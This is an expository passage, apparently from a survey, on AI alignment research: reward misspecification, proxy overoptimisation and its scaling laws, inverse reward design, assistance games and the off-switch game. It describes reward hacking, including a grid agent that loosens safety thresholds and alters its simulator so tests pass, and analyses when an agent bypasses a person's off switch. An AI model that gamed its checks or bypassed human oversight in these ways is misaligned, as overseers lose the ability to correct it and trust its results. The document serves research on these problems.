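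Sharing the advantage across a report's steps is correct on average, but it takes many samples. If good recommendations are equally common in successful and failed reports, the updates for and against them cancel over many groups, while opening the wrong ledger always occurs with failure. Tasks with more steps have more irrelevant updates to average out.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) criticises GSPO because its single ratio treats all tokens alike, whereas GRPO gives each token its own ratio. But GRPO's ratio only tracks how far the model has moved since it wrote the draft, not which token caused the failure. *HISPO* proposes dividing outputs into segments according to the model's uncertainty about the next token. Another version of GSPO accepts a different advantage for each token, but as *Glasseek* (2026) notes, it is numerically identical to the standard one if all the advantages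 in an output are equal, so someone still has to judge the individual steps.

Reward models that score each step provide such judgments, but they introduce a new proxy. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 43 per cent of the reward gained by training on step scores disappeared when researchers rephrased the responses, which means that much of the gain had come from wording. Potential shaping is safer because it preserves the ranking of complete runs. For example, the agent could receive a bonus for opening the current ledger and lose that bonus on submission. Shaping helps only if the algorithm uses the timing of rewards, and GRPO in its usual form does not, because it adds up all the rewards into one number for the entire output.

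### Goals about the spread of outputs

Suppose the director will ask for many drafts over the year and wants half of them to lead with finances and half with staffing. No reward for single drafts can make this mixture the unique best policy. If finance-led drafts earn r₁, staffing-led drafts earn r₂, and q is the share that lead with finances, the average reward is

q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂.

This is highest at q = 1 if r₁ is larger and at q = 0 if r₂ is larger. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, every mixture is equally good, but training will probably still change the mixture. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, when several kinds of output are equally correct, the kind that was most common at the start eventually takes over.

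Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, make the reward depend on the whole group. Their method sorts the sampled outputs into categories and, in its simplest form, gives each output a reward equal to

target share of its category − observed share in the group.

If 12 of 16 drafts lead with finances, each of those 12 gets a reward of 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and each of the other 4 gets 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. With very large groups, following this reward reduces the squared difference between the actual and target shares. Kulkarni and colleagues also derive rewards from other measures of distance, including the KL divergence, which respond more strongly when a wanted category becomes rare. They combine the chosen reward with the usual one for correctness.

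They tested this on mathematics problems that a model could answer in any of five languages, and on programming problems that it could solve in any of five programming languages. Each run started from a model that used all five about equally. Training for correctness alone made the model concentrate on Chinese in one set of mathematics problems, Spanish in another, and Python for programming. MaD-RL kept the shares close to equal, and could also be given a target mixture that left two languages out. Its accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with correctness-only training, perhaps partly because the model is better in some languages than in others.

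The method cannot recover a category that has disappeared. If all 16 drafts lead with finances, they all get the same reward for spread, and subtracting the group mean reduces that reward to zero. In some runs, a wanted category fell below 2 per cent of outputs.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparisons across samples by having the model put several different answers into one output and rewarding it for each correct one. An ordinary reward can then score the spread of answers, because they are all in the same output. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms, this method scored 0.79 for covering the correct diagnoses, compared with 0.62 for sampling three times from a model trained to give one answer. But the diagnosis it listed first was right only 42 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a single answer from the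 one-answer model, so a doctor who reads only the first diagnosis would be worse off.

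## Deciding how hard to optimise the proxy

Developers choose how many training steps to run, how many drafts an agent can pick from and how strongly to constrain it to stay near its reference policy. More steps, more drafts and a weaker constraint all raise the proxy score. True utility usually rises too at first, but it can later level off or fall, which researchers call overoptimisation.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

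*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world by L attributes that someone cares about. For the hospital group's report, these might include accurate totals, clear advice and candour about risks. U* rises with every attribute, but so does a cost function C, and a state is feasible only if C is at most 0. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L.

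Their first theorem is that if an agent optimises such a proxy until the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lower bound. Suppose the agent has settled on a state where candour, which the proxy doesn't mention, is above its lower bound. Reducing candour slightly leaves the proxy score unchanged and frees some resources. The agent can spend them on a mentioned attribute, such as accurate totals, and get a higher score. An agent that maximises the proxy would therefore not have settled on the original state.

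Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. True utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 for each of those and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true utility first rose and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

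The proof assumes a proxy that always rewards more of what it mentions. The sample rubric for the hospital report doesn't, because a report whose totals match the source gets 20 points for that and can't get more. Once a report has full marks, the agent gains nothing by taking more effort away from candour or by restoring it.

An attribute at its minimum may also be harmless, if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives a condition under which a low enough minimum is harmful. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the states with C ≤ 0 and true utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either violates C ≤ 0 or brings true utility below u. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any unmentioned attribute, optimisation eventually brings true utility down to any chosen u or lower if the attribute's lower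 bound is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that the guarantee holds for every such proxy only if the sets are compact.

In the proof, compactness ensures that, among the states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. If the unmentioned attribute can fall further from there, the agent can make the same trade, giving up some of it for more of a mentioned attribute, and get a higher score. Maximising the proxy therefore leads the agent to a state worth less than u.

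### Whether true utility has to fall

Neth objects that compactness is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If no state is worth less than −10, the set of feasible states worth at least −10 contains every feasible state. That set isn't compact, because the condition ignores the lower bounds on attributes, so attributes can fall without limit while the state stays feasible. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a U* that runs from 0 to 1, like the one for the director's reports, although optimising a proxy can also do harm there.

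Compactness is too weak because it doesn't imply that anything gets worse. It implies only that things would get worse if some lower bound were low enough. Neth's example has two features, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can go below 0, and the constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The proxy is highest when y is 0 and 2^x is 19, so x is about 4.25 and true utility is also 4.25. Moving to this point lowers true utility for an agent that starts from (3, 3), where it is 6, but raises it slightly for one that starts from (2, 2), where it is 4. Compactness holds in both cases.

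Looking only at the end point misses much of what happens on the way. Suppose the agent starts from (3, 3) and gives up y only when it has to.

| x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

An agent that starts from (2, 2) can raise x to 4 without changing y, which raises true utility from 4 to 6. Gaining the last 0.25 of proxy score then lowers true utility by 1.75, to 4.25. Someone who compared only the start with the finish would see a modest improvement and not notice that most of the available gain had been lost.

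Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. Minimal Balance requires every best state to keep at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. It holds here because true utility is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both 3.32. Together with the first theorem, it implies that maximising the proxy never gives the best result. Actual Balance requires some unmentioned feature to be above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum to be worse than the start. It holds when the start is (3, 3) but not when it is (2, 2). When it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

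Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but a designer can check whether it holds without a formula for U*, by asking whether the director would prefer the present reports to any report with no candour, however accurate and well written. If the director would, and if the rubric omits candour and always rewards more of everything else, optimising the rubric without limit will end badly. The conditions don't show when the harm will start, because the first theorem describes only where optimisation ends.

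Neth also uses the model to decide whether to use a proxy at all. Finding and maximising the true utility function involves some disutility, and is worthwhile if this is less than the utility the proxy loses compared with the best state. In the example, that loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, wherever the agent starts.

### Rare outputs and small average errors

A proxy can also account for every relevant attribute and still badly misjudge a few outputs. For example, besides the director's four reports, the agent might write a fifth, G, which is worthless but gets a perfect 1.0 from proxy P2. The agent produces G once in a thousand drafts, and the other four are equally common among the rest.

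G raises P2's mean squared error only from 0.0156 to 0.0166 and lowers its correlation with U* only from 0.90 to 0.89. But it triples P2's regret, from 0.3 to 0.9, because P2 now ranks the worst report first. The table shows the results when the agent writes n drafts and submits the one that P2 scores highest. The last column gives the standard upper bound on the KL divergence between this policy and submitting a single draft, ln n − (n − 1)/n.

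| Drafts | Average P2 score | Average true utility | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 8.2 |

True utility is highest with three drafts. With more drafts, it falls towards 0.6 because P2 wrongly ranks B above A, and below 0.6 because G appears more often. The proxy score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect this fall.

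A tester who measures average error can rule out such a report only if the mean squared error is below 0.001, since G alone contributes that much. For an output that appears once in a billion drafts, the error would have to be below a billionth. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates learned rewards by regret as well as by prediction error on outputs from the reference policy.

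### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves for language models. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human judges, so the true score was available at every stage. They fitted proxies of different sizes to its judgments and then optimised each proxy, either by choosing the best of n outputs or by reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the formula

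R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times as large. Since the KL divergence is d squared, a policy that moves about 7.4 times as far as the peak, measured by KL, has lost everything it gained.

Larger proxy reward models reached higher gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with their size. As KL divergence grew, reinforcement learning improved the policy more slowly than best-of-n sampling did, and also overoptimised it more slowly. A KL penalty during training raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score, so in those experiments the penalty was no better than stopping earlier.

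Later work found the same shape in direct alignment algorithms, even though these train a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the same formula fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

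The evidence on model size is mixed. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference, but they tested only two sizes. In the direct alignment experiments, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. In other experiments, more capable agents often got higher proxy rewards but lower true rewards. These results can all be right, because a larger model may learn a better proxy and also be better at finding the faults in a given one.

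The 2022 study gave no clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

Their model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Within a KL budget of K, no policy can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. The best of 2M draws is at most about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean. If every response is relevant to the task, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow 5.2,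 an increase of only 37 per cent for 500 times as much data.

This suggests that the KL budget should grow in line with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify about 2.3 more units of KL. In best-of-n sampling, where the KL is about ln n − 1, that means roughly ten times as many drafts.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They chose the best n for each proxy, up to 8,192 drafts. For the smallest proxy and labels without noise, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, and it fitted slightly better than √(ln M) for that proxy when the labels were noisy. The experiments are strong evidence that the peak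 grows slowly with data, but only weak evidence for the exact formula. The researchers also used the gold model to find each peak, which a developer working with real people can't do.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL limit of σ√(2K) depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. With other distributions, a tiny KL budget may allow an enormous proxy score. Suppose the proxy score is the true utility plus an error, and the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion outputs.

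Suppose a policy produces one of those outputs once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.02, because so few outputs change. But its average proxy score rises by at least 1,000, while its true utility may hardly change. With normally distributed errors, the same KL divergence would allow a rise of at most 0.2 standard deviations.

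Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this difference is general. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies under a KL penalty obtain arbitrarily high reward but no more true utility than the base model. If the error is light-tailed, weakening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

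Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, as many quantities in the world are. For example, an agent rewarded for trading profits might face a few opportunities that pay far more than the rest.

A rubric score between 0 and 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors. If U* also lies between 0 and 1, a policy within a KL divergence of 0.02 of the reference can differ from it in average true utility by at most 0.1. Report G causes harm only when the developer allows a much larger KL divergence by letting the agent choose from hundreds of drafts.

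### Very capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two baselines to show how bad the result can be when an agent optimises a flawed proxy with great skill. The first is a policy that reflects no knowledge of the designer's wishes or of the world, such as that of an untrained humanoid robot, which will probably fall over and lie there. The second is an extremely capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes and might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The argument applies to cases where the capable agent does much worse than the untrained one. Performance is catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold set between the rewards these two baselines earn.

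Their main theorem states how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to keep such an agent above the threshold:

information ≥ D/p.

Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Here p is the highest of these chances. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, where the first lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and the second with probability slightly above the value of optimising an unrelated reward. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least about 4 million bits. One comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least that many comparisons. If p is one in a trillion, the minimum rises to about 4 trillion.

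A simplified case shows where 1/p comes from. All outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. The agent will be able to reach the outcomes in only one group, and the designer doesn't know which. In most of the groups, the outcome that scores highest on the proxy must therefore be good, and each group requires its own few bits.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and never updates it.
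- The agent then knows the environment and maximises the proxy perfectly.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution.
- What the designer wants is independent of what turns out to be attainable.

If the rewards of different outcomes are independent, an agent cannot generalise. Learning that one report with false totals is bad would not help it judge another. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes, where an agent can generalise perfectly within a cluster but not between clusters. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a cluster. They argue that p will still be tiny, because if one outcome is out of reach, similar outcomes probably are too.

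This is plausible for some clusters but not for others. "A report with correct totals and honest advice" describes a huge number of possible files, and a competent agent can almost always produce one of them. If the director's preferences depended only on such broad categories, p would be close to 1 and the limit would shrink to a few bits. The theorem is therefore more worrying for an agent that runs an energy grid, one of the paper's examples, than for one that writes reports. The grid agent's proxy counts power cuts and passed simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid either step after seeing it, but could not list every such step in advance.

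Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent maximises the expected proxy reward multiplied by λ, minus its KL divergence from an uninformed policy. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the uninformed policy. The result requires only that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. Limiting the agent's capability can thus produce good outcomes as well as prevent catastrophe. But the theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable proxy and λ, and the guaranteed improvement may be small.

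### Means treated as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), by the same three researchers, describes a proxy that fails because it rewards useful steps as if they were valuable in themselves. Its example, adapted here to the hospital group, has three states. While the agent waits for the year's accounts to close, it earns 0 per step, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of ending the wait. Then it gathers the ledgers, which causes the director's staff some trouble and earns −1. From there it can deliver the report, which earns 20 and starts the next wait, or it can keep gathering ledgers.

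The best policy delivers each report as soon as possible and earns an average true reward of 0.19 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives +1 for gathering ledgers. Delivering reports then earns an average proxy reward of 0.21 per step, but gathering ledgers forever earns 1. The agent that is optimal under the proxy never delivers a report, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

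The error is small compared with the 20 points for a report, but the agent can collect the wrong reward at every step and the right one only about once in a hundred steps. The paper proves that confusing a state's own reward with its value as a route to later rewards, to any fixed degree, has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. Potential shaping would avoid the problem because the agent would lose the bonus when it left the state where it earned it.

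Common methods of fitting rewards can cause this confusion because they don't account for Knox and colleagues' point that people judge an extract of behaviour partly by where it leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where people compare single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant.

Something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Patients start by resisting a compulsion for a minute and build up to longer periods. If the learned reward counts each short success, the system may keep patients at one minute indefinitely, because it gets no more reward from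 a patient who is cured. The paper acknowledges that its formal definition of confusion is probably too narrow for such cases, but the incentive is easy to recognise.

### Where to stop, and what one has to know

Every method for limiting the damage relies on some information about the true utility.

| Method | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|
| Penalise departures from a reference policy | An acceptable reference policy and a suitable penalty |
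| Keep unmentioned attributes fixed | What those attributes are |
| Stop early, with a guarantee | A limit on how far the proxy's direction is from the true one |
| Stop when results get worse | Whether true utility is rising or falling |
| Revise the proxy at intervals | Which attributes matter most at the moment |
| Refit the reward model during training | New judgments, or how likely the old outputs were when sampled |

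The usual choice is a penalty, which, as Liu and colleagues explain, discourages a policy from moving so far that it exploits weaknesses in the reward model. Suppose the agent optimises P2 under a KL penalty of weight β, with report G among the possible drafts. With β at 0.2 or 0.1, the best policy has an average true utility of 0.68, higher than any number of drafts achieved in the earlier table. With β at 0.05 it falls to 0.47, and with β at 0.02 almost to zero. The safe range of β is fairly wide, but the proxy scores don't show where it ends. The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues offers a guarantee, but using it requires knowing the proxy's correlation with the true reward.

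A direct way to protect unmentioned attributes is to forbid the agent to change them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, provided the proxy agrees with U* whenever those attributes keep their starting values. But designers often leave attributes out because they didn't think of them or can't measure them.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for early stopping. Like the STARC distances, it compares reward functions by the angle between their directions of improvement. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, a policy that follows the proxy's direction also improves the true reward at first. When the policy reaches the edge of what is possible, it has to change direction, which may lower the true reward. The rule stops training before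 any true reward within the assumed angle of the proxy could fall.

The rule prevented the decline in every experiment. But because it has to allow for the worst true reward within that angle, it often stops optimisation too soon. The average loss was between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule is also no longer guaranteed to prevent the decline.

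Neth suggests a less demanding approach called "chill optimization", which is to optimise the best available proxy, stop if things are getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, not its level. In the example that started from (2, 2), it would stop the agent soon after x reached 4, with true utility close to 6. But it can't prevent an immediate decline, and effects may appear late. If lenders notice missing risks only when a loan comes up for renewal, a year of reports may already have gone out. Something other than the agent may also have caused the decline. The approach also requires an agent that lets people switch it off.

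Revising the proxy can work better than stopping the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the rise in true utility per unit of cost spent on it. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, y is four times as sensitive as x, so the designer should switch the proxy from x to y. The agent would then give up some x for more y until both reached 3.32, the best possible state, where the designer would stop it.

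"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that a proxy made up of the attributes to which true utility is most sensitive improves true utility for small enough changes, provided that the agent doesn't waste resources and moves slowly compared with how often people check it. If the agent might waste resources, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once, because it could destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. A stronger result is that the process converges to the best state if people keep revising the proxy so that it always includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent keeps all the others fixed. Neth replies that measuring sensitivities means measuring true utility, and that people use proxies because they can't measure it. Even without such a measurement, a director might be able to say that the next hour should go into checking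 the totals and not the layout.

Developers who use a learned reward model can refit it as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to training the reward model on the initial policy's outputs and then using it to score a later policy's. Its method gives more weight to old comparisons whose outputs the current policy is more likely to produce, and refits the model every few updates. This clearly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without any new labels. The method requires knowing how likely the initial policy was to produce each old output. It also can't correct the score of an output that nobody compared, and in a dataset of a few hundred drafts, report G may well be one. New feedback can correct such scores, but Wang and colleagues report that the benefit shrinks with each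 round of retraining.

A developer can also avoid building the proxy into the model. Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that when objectives may change, it is often better to train a model without them and apply them to its results afterwards. Training on a fixed reward can amplify the reward's errors and makes it harder to serve a different objective later. This approach depends on people applying their preferences well afterwards, and Gans grants that building them in may be better when applying them later takes too much effort. Choosing from a thousand drafts with P2 is no safer than training on it, as report G shows. But a director who discovers the mistake can correct the scorer and choose again from the same drafts, whereas a model trained to write G would need retraining.

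## Making the agent treat the stated objective as evidence

With penalties, stopping rules and revised proxies, the agent still maximises û, so people have to notice when this goes wrong. The main alternative is to have the agent aim at U* itself. Since nobody can give it U*, the agent starts with a probability distribution over what U* might be. It then treats a rubric, an instruction or a correction from the director as evidence and updates the distribution.

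### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to a written reward function. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works on her test maps, but the robot then encounters lava, which she never considered. A robot that takes her reward function literally has no reason to avoid the lava and may drive into it.

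The central assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that work well in the setting they had in mind. Write V(û; U*) for the average true utility that an agent would achieve in that setting by optimising û. The probability that a designer whose true utility is U* writes û is then

P(û | U*) = exp(β · V(û; U*)) / Z(U*),

where β is larger for a more skilful designer, and Z(U*) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written. Bayes' rule gives the agent's belief after receiving û:

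P(U* | û) ∝ P(U*) · exp(β · V(û; U*)) / Z(U*).

Suppose Alice had to choose between two proxies, one that penalises grass and one that ignores terrain. If she minds grass, the behaviour that the first proxy produces on her map is worth 10 to her, and the behaviour from the second is worth 8. If she doesn't mind grass, the values are 9 and 10, because avoiding it means a detour. With β at 1, she writes the first proxy 88 per cent of the time if she minds grass and 27 per cent of the time if she doesn't. A robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely should be 77 per cent sure that she minds grass after receiving the first proxy.

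But the proxy gives the robot no evidence about Alice's view of lava. Her map has no lava, so V is the same whether she hates it or likes it, and the robot's belief about her view doesn't change.

The same reasoning applies to the sample rubric that ranked report D above report A. If its author was thinking only of drafts based on the current ledger, all of those drafts would have earned the 20 points for correct totals, and any other weight would have produced the same ranking. The choice of 20 is then very weak evidence of how bad wrong totals would be. An agent that reasoned this way would trust the rubric on ordinary drafts but not its score for D.

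This uncertainty has no effect if the robot simply maximises expected reward, because that is the same as maximising the average of the possible reward functions. Suppose a route across a lava cell takes four steps and a detour takes eight, each step has a reward of −1, and the robot assigns equal probability to the cell having a reward of −10, 0 or +10. Crossing has an expected value of −4 and the detour −8, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward function in a sample from the posterior. Crossing then has a value of −14, so the robot takes the detour.

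Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every option's features can change which option looks safest. The best results came from measuring rewards relative to typical behaviour in the training setting.

On simulated maps with 5 per cent lava, a robot that treated its proxy objective as evidence of the true one entered lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally, even when it had no lava detector and observed only 50 noisy numbers for each cell. The task was much harder when the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier, which had to label lava as a familiar terrain type.

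A robot that plans this way also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the posterior to be more useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

### Discounting rewards that the model is unsure of

The agent can also be cautious with less computation by measuring how much several reward models disagree, without computing the posterior. Suppose three reward models score report A at 0.70, 0.68 and 0.72, and the worthless report G, which proxy P2 wrongly rated highly, at 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. G has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.70. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average leaves 0.68 for A and 0.45 for G, so the agent submits A.

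Singha's method gives a reward less weight during training when either of two kinds of disagreement is large. The first is the spread among several estimates of an action's long-run value, which tends to be wide where the agent has little experience. The second is the spread among annotators' ratings. In a comparison with nine standard methods, the method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in grid worlds and kept safety violations near zero with up to 30 per cent noise in the annotations, though the annotators were simulated. Singha also proves that training with these reduced weights settles on a single solution, but not that the solution is a good one.

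The method assumes that the average error in the reward is bounded by a function that rises with the two kinds of disagreement. This assumption fails when everyone makes the same mistake. If all the annotators skimmed the reports and admired D's layout, they would agree about D, and the agent would trust D's score when it should have discounted that score the most.

### Assistance games

Alice's robot learns from one message, written before it set out. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the person and the agent keep learning from each other. In their model, now usually called an assistance game, both players receive the same reward at each step,

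R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the agent's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ. The agent has only a prior over it. Its goal is always to maximise the person's reward, so a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, without wanting any itself.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. The paper proves that finding such a pair reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see θ. In at least one best pair, both players' choices depend on the past only through the current state and the agent's belief about θ.

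The best pair of policies for the person and the robot often requires the person to teach the robot. In the paper's example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. From that, the robot would conclude that staples matter more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

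The robot has to interpret the person's choice as one meant to inform it. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if the two were worth exactly the same, but under the best pair of strategies, the person makes this choice for paperclip values from about 0.45 to 0.55. Sometimes the most informative action is to do nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking game in which the person waits because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot.

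The best pair of policies assumes that the players can coordinate perfectly in advance, which the 2016 paper calls clearly infeasible in reality. An agent that expects the director to be teaching it may misread a director who is just doing the work, which is another case of a misspecified model of the person.

### The off-switch game

Several of the safeguards for a fixed proxy require the agent to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to find out when an agent would allow this. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4.

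| Agent's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a person who knows the value | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Defer to a person who errs one time in five | 0.8 × 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.32 |

Deferring is best because the person's decision carries information about U*. If the agent treated the switch as a random event, the expected value of deferring would be a weighted average of the first two rows, which can never exceed the better of them.

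With a person who always decides correctly, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two choices is

min(expected gain when the action is good, expected loss avoided when it is bad).

Here that is min(0.6, 0.8), or 0.6. It is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either way, however confident it is.

This is no longer true if the person makes mistakes. Let p be the agent's probability that the action is good. Acting is worth 3p − 2, and deferring to a person who errs one time in five is worth 1.2p − 0.4. Acting is better when p exceeds 8/9. At p = 0.9, acting is worth 0.70 and deferring 0.68, so the agent bypasses the person.

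An agent should sometimes bypass the person it serves. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. If the agent is 90 per cent confident that its action is good, and that confidence is accurate, bypassing the person serves them slightly better than deferring. But if the action is in fact good only 60 per cent of the time, the overconfident agent gets −0.2, whereas deferring would have given 0.32.

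In simulations, the agent was most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The calculation also requires the sizes of the gains and losses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that an observer may be unable to learn these from a person who is still discovering what they like.

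### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with only around ten or twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents one with more than 10^400. In this game, a person builds a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players earn +1 for each correct block placement or removal and −1 for each incorrect one.

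A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Most of the assistant's placements were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the system that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. One neural network suggests actions, estimates how well things will turn out, predicts which block belongs at each location and predicts what the person will do next. The search relies on the last two predictions because it can't observe the plan or the person's intentions. With the same simulated builder, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best version of the standard algorithm.

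Training the assistant requires a simulated person. Models that simply maximised reward built much faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly. Models that imitated people built too slowly because small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. They used this model as the builder to compare the assistant with two others that they trained more like today's language models.

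| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

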